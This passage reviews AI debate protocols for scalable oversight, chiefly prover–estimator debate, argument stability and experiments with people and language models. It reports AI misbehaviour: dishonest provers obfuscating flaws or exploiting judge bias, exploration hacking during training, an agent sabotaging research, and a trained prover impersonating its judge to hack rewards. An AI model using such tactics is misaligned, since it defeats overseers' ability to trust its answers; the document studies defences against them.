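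They also suggest having one model propose and defend a solution while the other assesses the evidence. Most debate experiments have given both debaters the same role. The estimator's probabilities could come from repeated samples of a model's answer or from the probabilities the model assigns to the words "true" and "false". A developer could also ask both models to rate each step of an argument and compare their ratings.

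Li and colleagues consider the leader–follower result a weakness because the estimator's winning strategy depends on the prover's, possibly in a complicated way. They expect training to be more stable when honesty is a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the other side does.

### An average that no single question has to meet

The judge can't use the soundness theorem to decide whether a particular answer is right. A dishonest prover may win a lucky bet at the leaf, so its reward in a single debate is only loosely related to whether it was right. A developer can use the average reward to tell whether training has worked, because a prover without stable arguments it can defend will average less than the known level for honest answers. But the average doesn't show which questions the prover still gets wrong, and these could all be of one type.

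Brown-Cohen and colleagues thought a guarantee of this kind could probably hold only on average, though they hadn't proved it. Li and colleagues have since designed a different protocol that works on every question in the same class of problems. In their protocol, the opponent can reject a decomposition that is too sensitive to errors. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random with suitable probabilities.

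### When the prover knows more than the estimator

In the four-subclaim example, the prover didn't know which subclaim was false. If it does know and the estimator doesn't, it can bet "too high" on the false one and gain 3/4 for certain, twelve times the reward for admitting that the conclusion is false. The protocol never penalises the prover for writing a false subclaim, and in this case it rewards the prover for writing one and then exposing it.

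The theorem rules this out by letting the estimator run the prover's strategy, which gives it access to anything the prover uses to choose its bets. Before setting its probabilities, the estimator can work out which subclaim the prover would select and how it would bet. If the prover would pick the third subclaim and bet "too high", the estimator can lower that probability.

A developer could try to meet this assumption by using two copies of one model and letting the estimator see the prover's reasoning, as Irving suggested. Chen and colleagues doubt that developers can count on two equally able models, which is one of their reasons for avoiding debate. Training may also weaken the assumption, since copies that start out identical can learn different things in different roles.

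### When people err in the same direction

The theory treats the judge's answer at a leaf as correct by definition. Charlie Steiner, a reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, asked what would happen if people had a systematic bias, such as always finding positive-sounding claims probable and negative-sounding claims improbable. The prover writes the subclaims and selects among them, so it could exploit such a bias. The estimator might respond by predicting what people will say instead of what is true. But biased answers can be inconsistent, and Steiner argued the prover could then catch the estimator either disagreeing with people or contradicting itself.

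This could happen because the estimator has to give a claim a probability before it sees how the prover will split it. Suppose people would accept all the subclaims if the prover worded them cheerfully, which would make the claim true, but would reject them if it worded them gloomily. If the estimator gives the claim a probability of 1/2, the prover can bet that this is too low and use the cheerful wording, or bet that it is too high and use the gloomy wording. Either way it can gain half the stake, unless the estimator gives the subclaims probabilities that the judge will contradict. Any other first estimate lets the prover gain more by betting in one direction.

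Irving replied that a debate is a shortcut for an enormous computation in which people would judge every branch of the tree. The protocol is supposed to make the shortcut roughly match the full computation's result. Whether the full computation is safe is a separate problem. If people are biased, it may already be unsafe, and a faithful shortcut will reproduce its errors. Irving called this a big issue and hoped that some protocols could tolerate certain kinds of systematic error.

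His 2025 post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes one candidate. It assumes that people are wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which. The opponent may therefore replace people's answers on up to that fraction of questions with any answers it likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the prover can win only with an argument that survives all such changes, much like the ε-robust conclusions in single-prover protocols. It is unclear whether the rule helps when their computing power is limited.

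The opponent's list of overruled questions would be too long to write down, so Irving suggests saving a copy of the opponent and asking it, afresh each time, whether it would overrule a given question. The judge can ask the copy about randomly chosen questions to check that it doesn't overrule too many. But the copy would have to decide in advance how to treat a huge number of questions, which it may not be able to do.

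How often people are right also depends on which questions are counted. People might be right about 99 per cent of the questions they normally encounter, but trained debaters might steer almost every debate towards the other 1 per cent. A developer can watch the debaters to see which questions reach the judge, but would still have to assume how often people answer those questions correctly.

One reader of the post also objected that if the opponent can choose what to overrule after seeing the question under debate, it might overrule the answers to every relevant question, since these are a tiny share of all possible questions. Even an honest prover would then struggle to win. Another reader asked how anyone could set ε without correct answers to compare with people's answers. According to the reply, larger and more expert teams could sometimes provide better answers. Otherwise, a developer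 could raise ε until the system stopped making progress and then lower it slightly, though this option "isn't amazing".

### The place of an average guarantee in a safety case

A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use for a given purpose. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for about 12 hours at a time, replacing one to two weeks of human work. It then sends back something like a research paper, and the operators reset the datacentre. The argument rests on four claims:

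- training has brought the agent close to an equilibrium of the debate game;
- near such an equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases;
- further training during deployment keeps the error rate below a set limit;
- the agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome with that error rate.

The researchers had prover–estimator debate in mind for the second claim. Its average guarantee is enough there because the fourth claim restricts the agent to settings where a few mistakes do little damage. If the agent makes 2,000 decisions in one run with an error rate of 1 per cent, it can make about 20 mistakes, and the guarantee doesn't limit where they fall. The developer therefore has to show that no 20 decisions could combine to cause serious harm.

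Theorems about equilibria can't fully establish the first claim, because a model might avoid trying high-reward strategies during training so that training doesn't reinforce them. Researchers call this exploration hacking. One proposed check is to keep the prover fixed and train the estimator further. If the prover's reward hardly falls, the researchers would count that as evidence that the prover wasn't exploration hacking. They say nobody yet knows how to obtain robust guarantees against exploration hacking.

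The sketch also assumes that people's answers reliably reward the truth. It limits the agent to technical questions about AI research, where its authors expect less systematic bias than in questions about values. Irving, a co-author, told Steiner that safety research was a particular worry, because many organisations plan to automate it and people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that training pressure concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, and that models with shared weights and training data may make similar mistakes.

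A correct answer may still be harmful. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters can behave honestly and still disclose unwanted information through the transcript. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also want future protocols to address the possibility that debaters hide information in their subclaims.

According to the safety case, no one can yet make a strong argument along these lines, though it expresses hope that better techniques will change this. Its present argument covers only low-stakes settings. Where a single decision could cause serious harm, a low average error rate would not be enough, because a harmful mistake could be among the errors it allows.

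## Stability: which honest arguments prover–estimator debate accepts

The soundness theorem for prover–estimator debate limits what a dishonest prover can earn, whatever kind of argument it writes. An honest prover has a guarantee only if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

### How far an error can grow in one split

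A split is ρ-stable if the parent's answer changes with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. This bound must hold however the errors are correlated.

Suppose a claim is the conjunction of four true subclaims, and the answer to each subclaim is wrong 1 per cent of the time. If the errors never coincide, the answer to the claim is wrong 4 per cent of the time, because any one error reverses it. So ρ is 4, and in general a conjunction of *q* true subclaims has ρ = *q*.

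Now suppose a claim holds if most of 12 studies support it, and eight do. The claim's answer changes only if the answers for at least two of those eight are wrong at once. If each answer is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the eight error rates add up to 8 per cent. Each change in the claim's answer requires at least two errors, so it happens at most 4 per cent of the time. Here ρ is also 4, although the claim has three times as many subclaims.

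| The claim needs | True subclaims | Wrong answers that reverse it | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of *q* subclaims | *q* | 1 | *q* |
| Most of 3 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Most of 12 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Most of 96 | 64 | 16 | 4 |
| Most of 96 | 49 | 1 | 49 |

A conjunction with a false subclaim has a ρ of only 1, because its answer stays "false" unless the answers for all its false subclaims are wrong at the same time. An honest prover can therefore defend "this conclusion is false" more easily than "this conclusion is true", provided it knows which subclaims are false.

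Complexity theorists already had a measure equivalent to ρ, called fractional block sensitivity. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims whose answers, if all reversed together, would reverse the parent's answer. There are two ways to calculate ρ from these blocks:

- Give each block a weight, so that the blocks containing any one subclaim have a total weight of at most 1, and make the overall total as large as possible. Multiplied by ε, the weights describe the most damaging pattern of errors.
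- Give each subclaim a weight, so that every block has a total weight of at least 1, and make the overall total as small as possible. The weights describe the most efficient way to check the subclaims.

The two totals are always equal. For example, in a three-way majority with all three subclaims true, any pair is a sensitive block. A weight of 1/2 on each of the three pairs gives a total of 1.5, and so does a weight of 1/2 on each of the three subclaims.

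The best weights can be uneven. Suppose a claim needs one essential premise and most of nine supporting studies, and all ten subclaims are true. The premise is a block by itself, so it needs a weight of 1. At least five studies must fail for the claim to lose its majority, so each study needs a weight of 1/5. The total is 2.8, and a judge who picks one subclaim to check in proportion to these weights would check the premise about 36 per cent of the time and each study about 7 per cent.

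### What an honest prover earns

The completeness theorem covers a prover that knows the right answer to every claim in its tree. If the tree has depth *d* and each split is ρ-stable, this prover can earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average against any estimator, however much computing power the estimator has.

The honest prover always bets in the right direction and then selects the subclaim with the worst estimate. Suppose the estimator's probability for the current claim is off by *e*, and its worst probability for a subclaim is off by *e*′. By stability, the random draw gives the claim the wrong answer with probability at most ρ*e*′, so the bet gains at least (*e* − ρ*e*′) times the stake.

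This can be negative, but the next stake is ρ times larger, so the next bet's starting error, *e*′, adds exactly what ρ*e*′ subtracted at the old stake. These terms cancel at every step down to the leaf, where the judge answers correctly and nothing is subtracted. The bets therefore add up to the estimator's error on the original question times the first stake, *e*/ρᵈ. The opening reward adds (1 − *e*)/ρᵈ⁺¹, and the total is never less than 1/ρᵈ⁺¹.

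In the running example, with ρ = 2 and a true conclusion, an estimator that accepts the conclusion loses the opening reward of 1/2,048 to the prover. If it gives the conclusion a probability of zero, it can spread its doubt over the steps until each has a probability of 1,023/1,024, and the prover gains 1/1,024 at the leaf. If it instead rejects the conclusion but accepts both halves of the argument, it contradicts itself and loses 1/1,024 on the first bet. Either way, it loses twice as much as it would by accepting the conclusion.

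The theorem would be much weaker without the requirement that the prover know the answers. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, Irving explained that the polynomial encodings used in interactive proofs could give any argument enough redundant evidence to make it stable, but the prover would have no way to answer the questions these encodings create.

### When stability saves work

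In the running example, the guaranteed reward of 1/2,048 is no better than that of a recursive debate in which the opponent picks a half at random each time. The win rates of honest and dishonest provers then differ by 1/1,024. Rearranging the tree doesn't help. Four-way splits would reduce the depth from ten to five, but ρ would rise to 4 and the honest reward would fall to 1/4,096.

Prover–estimator debate does better than uniform guessing when ρ is much smaller than *q*. Suppose every claim in a tree of depth 3 rests on an essential premise and a majority of nine studies, so *q* is 10 and ρ is 2.8. One of the 1,000 leaves lies under an essential premise at every level, so it can overturn the conclusion by itself. An opponent who picks subclaims uniformly at random reaches that leaf 1 time in 1,000, whereas the honest reward in prover–estimator debate is about 1/61.

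An opponent could also pick premises at random using the uneven weights, without estimating any probabilities. It would choose the essential premise 36 per cent of the time at each level and reach the decisive leaf about 1 time in 22.

### The error in the 2025 version

The error in the 2025 version of the protocol came from its use of conditional probabilities. The estimator assigned probabilities to the subclaims in order, each conditional on the answers already drawn at random for the earlier ones. The subclaim the prover selected kept its conditional probability.

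In the four-subclaim example, exactly one subclaim is false and nobody knows which. If the draw labels the first subclaim false, an estimator that expects exactly one false subclaim has to give each of the others a probability of 1. But the draw is independent of the truth, so each of the others is still false a quarter of the time. The prover can gain 1/4 on average by betting that the second subclaim's probability is too high, even though it doesn't know where the error is.

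The estimator could avoid this loss by giving each subclaim a probability of 3/4 regardless of the draw, but these independent estimates contradict its claim that the conclusion is false. An obfuscated argument therefore benefited the prover, which the soundness theorem was supposed to rule out.

The joint distribution in the revised protocol removes the problem. A selected subclaim keeps its overall probability (3/4 in the example) whatever the draw, so the prover gains nothing on average by betting against it.

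The 2025 definition required each conditional probability to be accurate to within ε, whatever the earlier answers were. Errors therefore couldn't cluster, and voting could reduce them. Brown-Cohen and Irving described a stable argument as one where someone who believes each subclaim with 90 per cent probability should believe the claim with, say, 95 per cent.

If the limit applies only to each subclaim's overall probability of error, as in the definition of ρ above, errors can cluster. Suppose all three subclaims in a three-way majority are true and the estimator gives each a probability of 90 per cent. It can still assume that errors always come in twos, with a 5 per cent chance for each of the three pairs of subclaims. The probability it gives the claim is then only 85 per cent. No split can guarantee that errors shrink, because ρ is at least 1 whenever the subclaims affect the answer,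 so a good argument can only keep errors from growing much.

### Independent and correlated evidence

The 2025 version also had a theorem about how a prover could build stable arguments. If every question put to a person had enough independent pieces of evidence, the prover could replace each single judgement with a majority vote and repeat the voting at every level of the tree. The construction follows John von Neumann's 1956 method for building reliable circuits from unreliable parts. It needs a lot of evidence: even three-way votes at each of ten levels would take 3¹⁰, or 59,049, independent pieces for every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues reduced the number of levels by using much wider splits.

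Without such evidence, the stability of an honest argument is only an assumption.

Majority votes are much less reliable when the evidence isn't independent. Suppose 101 studies address a question and each has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong:

- If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong less than once in 10²² cases.
- If all the studies use one database, which is flawed with a probability of 10 per cent, they fail together and the majority is wrong 10 per cent of the time.
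- If the errors always strike 51 studies at a time, the majority is wrong almost 20 per cent of the time.

A judge who checks one study finds an error 10 per cent of the time in every case, so the judge can't detect the difference by checking studies one at a time. The last figure is the limit that ρ sets, since 101/51 is about 1.98.

*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, an unreviewed forum post about the 2025 theorem, shows that even weak correlation limits how much reliability more evidence can add. If the errors of any two studies have a correlation of 0.01, the average of any number of studies is no more reliable than the average of 100 independent ones. This comparison understates the risk to a majority vote. Under the post's bound, a vote among studies that are each wrong 10 per cent of the time could fail in about 0.6 per cent of cases, however many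 studies it included.

The post suggests estimating the correlation from many past debates with the same prover and distrusting votes when the bound is too high. A prover could defeat this by supplying independent evidence until an important case arose. The prover also chooses the evidence, so it can pick sources that share a flaw the judge has no reason to look for.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that nobody could verify independence by asking people about the individual pieces of evidence. They also noted that independence mattered for safety. Their protocol itself needed stability only so that honest provers could succeed. But if a developer replaced a judgement with a vote and the evidence was correlated, the vote could have a different answer from the original question, and a debate that correctly reported the vote's result would then give the wrong answer to that question.

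Code review has the same difficulty. An honest programmer can increase the stability of a claim about a program by supplying many tests, so that doubts about any single test matter little. But if one model wrote all the tests, they may all omit the same kind of input.

### Drawing a subclaim with the right weights

In October 2026, Li and colleagues, who include one of the designers of prover–estimator debate, published a protocol for stable arguments that needs no probability estimates. At each level:

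1. The prover splits the current claim and says whether each subclaim is true or false. These answers must imply its answer to the claim, or it loses.
2. The opponent calculates ρ for this combination of answers. If it exceeds an agreed limit, the prover loses.
3. The opponent draws one subclaim at random, using the weights that describe the most efficient check.

After *d* levels, the judge checks the prover's answer to the step they have reached.

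If the prover's answer to a claim is wrong, correcting all its wrong answers about the subclaims would reverse that answer. Those wrong answers therefore form a sensitive block. The block has weight at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ, so the draw selects a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ. Repeating this over *d* levels exposes the prover with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

If every split has an essential premise and nine studies, and the depth is 3, one debate exposes a wrong answer at least 1 time in 22. The opponent then needs 65 debates for a 95 per cent chance of exposing it. In the running example, it needs 3,067, the same number as a random audit with independent draws. The protocol is in effect a random audit whose weights suit the structure of the argument, with an opponent who rules out arguments that would take too long to audit.

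The opponent never has to judge whether a subclaim is true, so it can follow the same strategy against every prover. The guarantee holds for each question separately, and an honest prover with a stable argument wins every debate.

| | Prover–estimator debate | Li and colleagues' protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's task | Assign probabilities to combinations of answers | Limit ρ, then draw a subclaim |
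| Opponent's best strategy | Depends on the prover | The same against every prover |
| Guarantee against wrong answers | On average over questions | On every question |
| Honest prover with a stable argument | Earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average | Always wins |
| Chance of exposing a wrong answer | No guarantee for a single debate | At least 1/ρᵈ in each debate |

The new protocol also handles wide splits better, where the bound on the estimator's strategy becomes extremely large. For a majority vote, the opponent in the new protocol only has to give equal weight to every study that the prover says supports the claim. Less regular rules may be harder, because the number of possible blocks also grows exponentially.

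Li and colleagues call their protocol instance-optimal, meaning that no other protocol can do much better on any argument tree, not just the hardest ones. They treat the judge and an honest opponent as a single checker that sees the whole tree and can ask for human answers. If every split has a value of at least ρ, the checker needs about ρᵈ answers to be reliable. To have a 95 per cent chance of being right, it needs at least 0.9ρᵈ, which is 922 answers in the running example and 20 in the example with essential premises.

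The proof shows that some block of leaves could reverse the conclusion even though the checker is unlikely to ask about any of them. The sensitivities of the splits multiply down the tree, so the whole tree has a sensitivity of at least ρᵈ. However a checker distributes *m* questions, the chance that any of them falls in some such block is therefore at most *m*/ρᵈ. If the human answers in that block were reversed, the checker would usually not notice.

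The bound assumes that the leaves are different questions and that human judgement is a black box. It counts every human answer the opponent consults, including those the opponent predicts. Doubly-efficient debate doesn't contradict the bound. Its judge asks people about one disputed step, but the opponent has already read the entire argument and predicted their answer to each step.

This bound also applies to prover–estimator debate, so its more elaborate scoring doesn't extend the class of arguments that debate can check efficiently. Li and colleagues leave open whether some protocol could do better by exploiting the prover's limited computing power or some structure in human judgement.

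### How ρ-stability differs from ε-robustness

The single-prover protocols need an ε-robust conclusion, meaning one that stays the same if at most a fraction ε of the answers change. If the conclusion combines a fixed list of answers in one step, ε-robustness implies that ρ is at most about 1/ε, because equal weights on all the answers are then enough. A drug review that still reaches the same conclusion when 5 per cent of its answers are wrong therefore has a ρ of at most about 20. However, a low ρ doesn't imply robustness. A claim that needs one essential premise and most of 1,000 studies has a ρ of only 3 when all of them are true, but a single wrong answer about the premise reverses the conclusion. Robustness describes a whole procedure that the judge has in advance, while ρ describes one split at a time, so the prover can write its tree as the debate proceeds. But sensitivities can multiply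 with depth, which is why the running example isn't robust even though ρ is only 2 at each split.

### Honest arguments that need every step

Barnes objected to the stability condition in 2025. As she understood it, the condition required the error on a claim to be smaller than the largest error on its subclaims, which excluded every argument in which errors accumulate, including any proof that needs all its steps. The original problem was to tell honest arguments of this kind from obfuscated ones, so she didn't think the protocol had solved it, and she found the phrase "avoiding obfuscation" in the paper's title a bit misleading.

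When the stakes depend on ρ, the protocol can admit these arguments, but longer ones earn smaller rewards. With binary splits, an honest argument that needs all of its 32 steps earns at least 1/64. One with 1,024 steps earns 1/2,048, and one with about a million steps earns less than one two-millionth. Barnes had said that an honest argument must be both stable and compact, though each can partly make up for the other, and that what matters is how quickly the judge gains evidence about who is lying. The quantity ρᵈ⁺¹ expresses this trade-off, since it rises with both the sensitivity of each split and the depth of the tree.

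These rewards assume that the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose instead that the judge wrongly rejects 1 per cent of true steps. In the 32-step argument, an estimator that spreads its doubt evenly gives each step a probability of about 97 per cent. The judge accepts true steps 99 per cent of the time, so the prover still profits by betting that the estimate is too low. In the 1,024-step argument, the estimator gives each step about 99.9 per cent, so the same bet loses on average. The honest prover then does best not to bet, and earns nothing even though its conclusion is true.

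This supports restricting debate to stable arguments when people judge the steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare stability to the sensitivity analysis in a scientific review, where researchers leave out each study in turn to see whether the overall result changes. Li and colleagues say we should be very suspicious of an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgements and would fail if any one of them were wrong.

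Brown-Cohen and colleagues also argue that rejecting a sound argument is the safe error, because it makes the system less useful without rewarding a false answer. Mathematical proofs, where every step has to be right, don't need a debate if someone has written them in the language of a formal checker such as Lean. The checker can verify a million steps mechanically, so stability doesn't matter.

This answers Barnes's objection for mathematics, including the proof that the primality test works. It doesn't help with the iceberg arguments, or with a legal review whose steps are matters of judgement. For those, the prover has to find another argument that is shorter or draws on separate lines of evidence. Irving and his colleagues have not shown that most true conclusions have such an argument.

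To investigate this, Pfau proposed having two debaters read a textbook proof that the judge can't see and argue about whether the book uses one theorem to prove another. Checking the mathematics wouldn't settle the question, because a dishonest debater could present a correct proof that the book doesn't use. The honest debater would have to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear, and Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

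## What experiments with people and language models have tested

An experiment can test a defence against a prover that chooses its own decomposition only if the prover writes the subclaims, gains when the judge accepts a wrong answer, and makes errors that the opponent has trouble locating. The human debates at OpenAI came close to meeting these conditions in 2020, and obfuscation was still a problem when they ended. No experiment published since then appears to meet all of the conditions. Most later studies included an opponent but did not use a tree of subclaims. No one seems to have tested prover–estimator debate on an obfuscated argument, cross-examination using saved copies of a language model, or random audits of the steps in a model's argument.

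### The one attempt at prover–estimator debate

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained copies of a Llama model with about a billion parameters to play both sides of prover–estimator debate. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of several thousand words. The prover opened by claiming that one of the options was right. Stronger models judged each leaf by majority vote over several checks.

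After each batch of debates, Guan and Hou adjusted the estimator to bring its probabilities closer to the stronger models' verdicts. They rewarded the prover both for exposing bad estimates and for reaching correct answers, and updated it once for every five estimator updates.

Neither player clearly learned anything. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, the prover's average reward was mostly negative, and the prover's behaviour barely changed. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear learning either, and the largest took four days for 120 rounds of training. In a sample debate from the 3-billion version, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. The estimator put its probabilities close to 50 per cent at every level, even though it had access to the passage.

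Guan and Hou conclude that good incentives in theory don't guarantee that training will produce the intended behaviour, and they call the failure structural rather than an artefact of scale. Their results don't establish that it is structural. They list small models and shallow trees among their limitations, and experiments with a prover that can't write a coherent split can't show whether the protocol rewards honest ones. The paper describes two baselines, a single model that answers directly and a debate in which the opponent picks the subclaim, but gives results for neither, so it doesn't compare an estimator with an opponent.

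The set-up also differs from the theorem's. The estimator learned from verdicts on the subclaims, which a developer wouldn't have for claims that nobody can check, and it never had to give a joint distribution. Guan and Hou did not test arguments with hidden flaws, and say that such a test should wait until the players can learn the basic game.

### People judging whole debates

Ought's 2020 experiments combined verdicts on single steps, so nobody had to pick one deciding step, and errors were hard to hide because the trees were shallow. Later researchers usually showed judges the whole debate. Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes debates that unfold in a single transcript, with no tree and no single point for the judge to rule on. Anthropic expected this to make the process less brittle, but also expected that some questions would take an extreme amount of work to resolve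 and that others would perhaps be impossible to resolve.

The best-known human study of this kind is *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Michael and colleagues. Two people argued for opposing answers to a question about a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words. The judge had not read the story, but the debaters could show verified quotes from it. Judges chose the right answer 84 per cent of the time in debates, compared with 74 per cent when they heard only a single consultant, who had to argue for a wrong answer half the time. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that the team had hired half of New York University's debate team, and that judges' confidence was also better calibrated in the debates. According to Zhang and colleagues, many errors with a single consultant arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

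This study did reward deception, since one debater always had to defend a wrong answer. But the debaters didn't have to split their arguments into subclaims, and an opponent who had read the story could refute a lie by quoting from it. The ten-point gain shows how much judges benefit from an opponent who can find the error. Even then, they were wrong in about one debate in six.

Language models soon replaced the human debaters in studies that used the same kind of story. In two of these, Michael said, judges became more accurate as the debaters became stronger. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reviews one study in which training debaters against each other raised judges' accuracy by about 4 per cent. When DeepMind researchers tried tasks without a hidden text, such as difficult science questions, they did not get positive results. An opponent that reveals hidden quotes may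 therefore help the judge in a different way from one that finds a bad inference in an argument the judge can already read.

A newer study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), recorded judges' beliefs before and after a debate to separate its effect from what they already knew. Human judges improved after debates but not after hearing a single expert, when their accuracy went from 51.25 to 48.75 per cent. The results for language-model judges were mixed. In one comparison, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.85 to 90.40 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26 to 78.95 per cent, though this drop could be due to chance. Experiments that use a model in place of a person may therefore overestimate or underestimate how much debate helps human judges.

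### A critic in place of a tree

In most of the 2026 work, the prover writes one complete solution and a critic comments on it. The critic chooses what to attack, but only once, and the prover never has to split the disputed part further.

The largest of these studies, Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The same model played both prover and critic. The prover's reward was the share of the judge's eight sampled verdicts that favoured it, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, not for training.

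Without a critic, the prover learned to exploit the judge. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic, and its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy rose to 74.7 per cent and stayed there, compared with a peak of 72.6 per cent without one. A model trained directly on correct answers reached 77.3 per cent. The stability matters more than the two-point higher peak, because a developer without correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

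The critic had a word limit. In early trials without one, it wrote at length and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long critiques. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations and falsely accused the prover of misreading the question. Asking the prover to write its solution in short numbered steps, without a critic, lowered peak accuracy and didn't stop the exploitation.

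Kenton and colleagues also told some provers to give wrong answers. During training, the provers stopped following this instruction, probably because they could win more easily by solving the problem. That is encouraging for mathematics at this level, but it also means training gave them little incentive to make false answers hard to refute.

Another of their experiments bears more directly on obfuscation. They trained the critic on correct answers and found that it could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but learned much more slowly to convince the judge of its assessments. They attribute this to a stubborn judge or noisy feedback. A critic that can tell a solution is wrong but cannot point to the error would have the same difficulty, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

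Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked more directly at the critic's knowledge. They tested five pairs of stronger debaters and weaker judges on 976 programming problems and 120 abstract visual puzzles, without any training. The prover argued for its own solution, the critic could agree or disagree, and neither had to defend an answer it thought was false. The baseline was the same prover without a critic.

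On three pairs, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weighs right and wrong solutions equally, mostly because the judge rejected more wrong solutions. Adding the critic made no difference on the other two pairs, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognising a wrong solution and the judge checked the solution less often once it had a critic. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but the pattern is what the theory of recursive debate would predict. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

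Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested whether a better critic makes the prover more accurate. For each of 28 questions in programming, formal proof and visual puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, costing about $500 per question. The researchers then simulated training by favouring the solutions and critiques that did best with the judge. On the programming questions, favouring solutions that did well with the judge lowered accuracy, and adding a critic removed this effect. Also favouring the most effective critiques produced no measurable gain, though the samples were too small to rule out a modest one.

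To save money, the models were given no private space to reason. As a result, the critic often announced and then withdrew several errors before it found a real one, and by then the judge had stopped believing it. An opponent in recursive debate would face a similar problem if it had to search for a flaw in front of the judge.

One study, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), had two models work through their disagreement step by step to try to settle it together, and compared the result with an ordinary debate. The weakest judges did 6.3 per cent better on average with the collaborative format, while two groups of stronger judges did 3.7 and 2.8 per cent worse. The format depends on cooperation, so the result provides little evidence about a prover that is trying to hide something.

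The table compares the main studies with the conditions for testing the defence.

| Study | Prover splits its argument into subclaims | Prover gains by misleading the judge | Errors hard for the opponent to locate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | No | Yes, when defending a wrong answer | No; the opponent had read the story |
| Guan and Hou | Yes, in shallow trees | Not clearly; correct answers also earned reward | Not tested |
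| Kenton and colleagues | No | Yes | Not measured |
| Elasky and colleagues | No | No reward; it argued for its own answer | Not measured; in two pairs the critic was no better than the judge |
| Arcadia Alignment | No | Yes, through selection of winning solutions | Not measured |

A critic's success on a single solution is also weak evidence of how it would do on a deep tree. If an opponent in the running example picked the false child 90 per cent of the time, independently at each split, it would reach the false step after ten splits only 35 per cent of the time.

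### Audits of computations, not arguments

Researchers have tested random audits on computations that a machine can repeat exactly. In Xia and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, raising the number of tampered steps from five to ten cut the number of checks needed to 20 when every step was equally likely to be checked, and to six when training records guided the choice. But the researchers calculated these numbers afterwards, from runs in which they knew which steps they had tampered with. An auditor in practice wouldn't know how many steps had been tampered with or how well the records would reveal them.

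*IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes random audits to detect whether a company that answers queries with a language model is running the wrong computation. In its worked example, the company cheats in this way on one request in ten, and checking such a request has only a 1 per cent chance of detecting the cheating. An auditor then needs about 3,000 checks for a 95 per cent chance of catching the company. The audit would not catch a false argument from a model that was run as promised.

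Even the designs for cross-examination are incomplete. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists as an open problem whether prover–estimator debate could bring back counterarguments and cross-examination without losing its protection against obfuscation.

### Many shallow trials or a few deep ones

Irving attributes the shortage of evidence partly to experimental design. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, he said that underpowered studies had also discouraged the detailed work needed to understand obfuscation. He wanted more experiments with people and more datasets designed to provoke obfuscation.

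Barnes agreed that experiments were needed but warned against trying to improve them by aiming to beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin. That takes many trials, so each has to be cheap and shallow. She preferred well-trained judges who engage deeply with each question, and a stricter test: "did it get the correct answer with very high reliability". Irving replied that he had recently been urging the same standard on Pfau, because it had set Barnes's experiments apart from some later ones. They differ more over which weakness in the earlier work to stress than over the goal.

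The required sample sizes favour Barnes's position if the protocol works well. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference like that between 84 and 74 per cent, a study needs around 260 debates of each kind. By contrast, 29 correct verdicts in a row are enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that judges are right more than 90 per cent of the time on questions like those tested. With only 29 debates, researchers can spend many hours on each. Demonstrating 99 per cent reliability would take 299 correct verdicts in a row. Neither result would mean much if the dishonest debaters hadn't tried to obfuscate or didn't know how.

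*FindTheFlaws* (2025) collects long solutions to difficult problems in which experts have marked the errors. Researchers can use these marks to check whether a debater found the real flaw or won with a bad objection, which they can't tell from the verdict alone. To test obfuscation, they would also need errors that the experimenters can locate but the debaters can't.

Researchers also lack a common measure for comparing an opponent, an estimator and a random audit. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) argues that existing debate experiments don't generalise to other protocols. It proposes scoring each protocol by how much better a model does by telling the truth than by deceiving the judge, but demonstrates this only for debate.

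A small experiment could test selection directly. In the running example, someone other than the prover could plant one false step among the 1,024, tell both sides that the conclusion is wrong, and let the opponent choose a child at each of the ten splits. An opponent that guesses has less than a 1 in 200 chance of reaching the false step at least twice in 100 attempts. Two successes would therefore be good evidence that the opponent had some information about where the error was, regardless of how the judge decided the debate.
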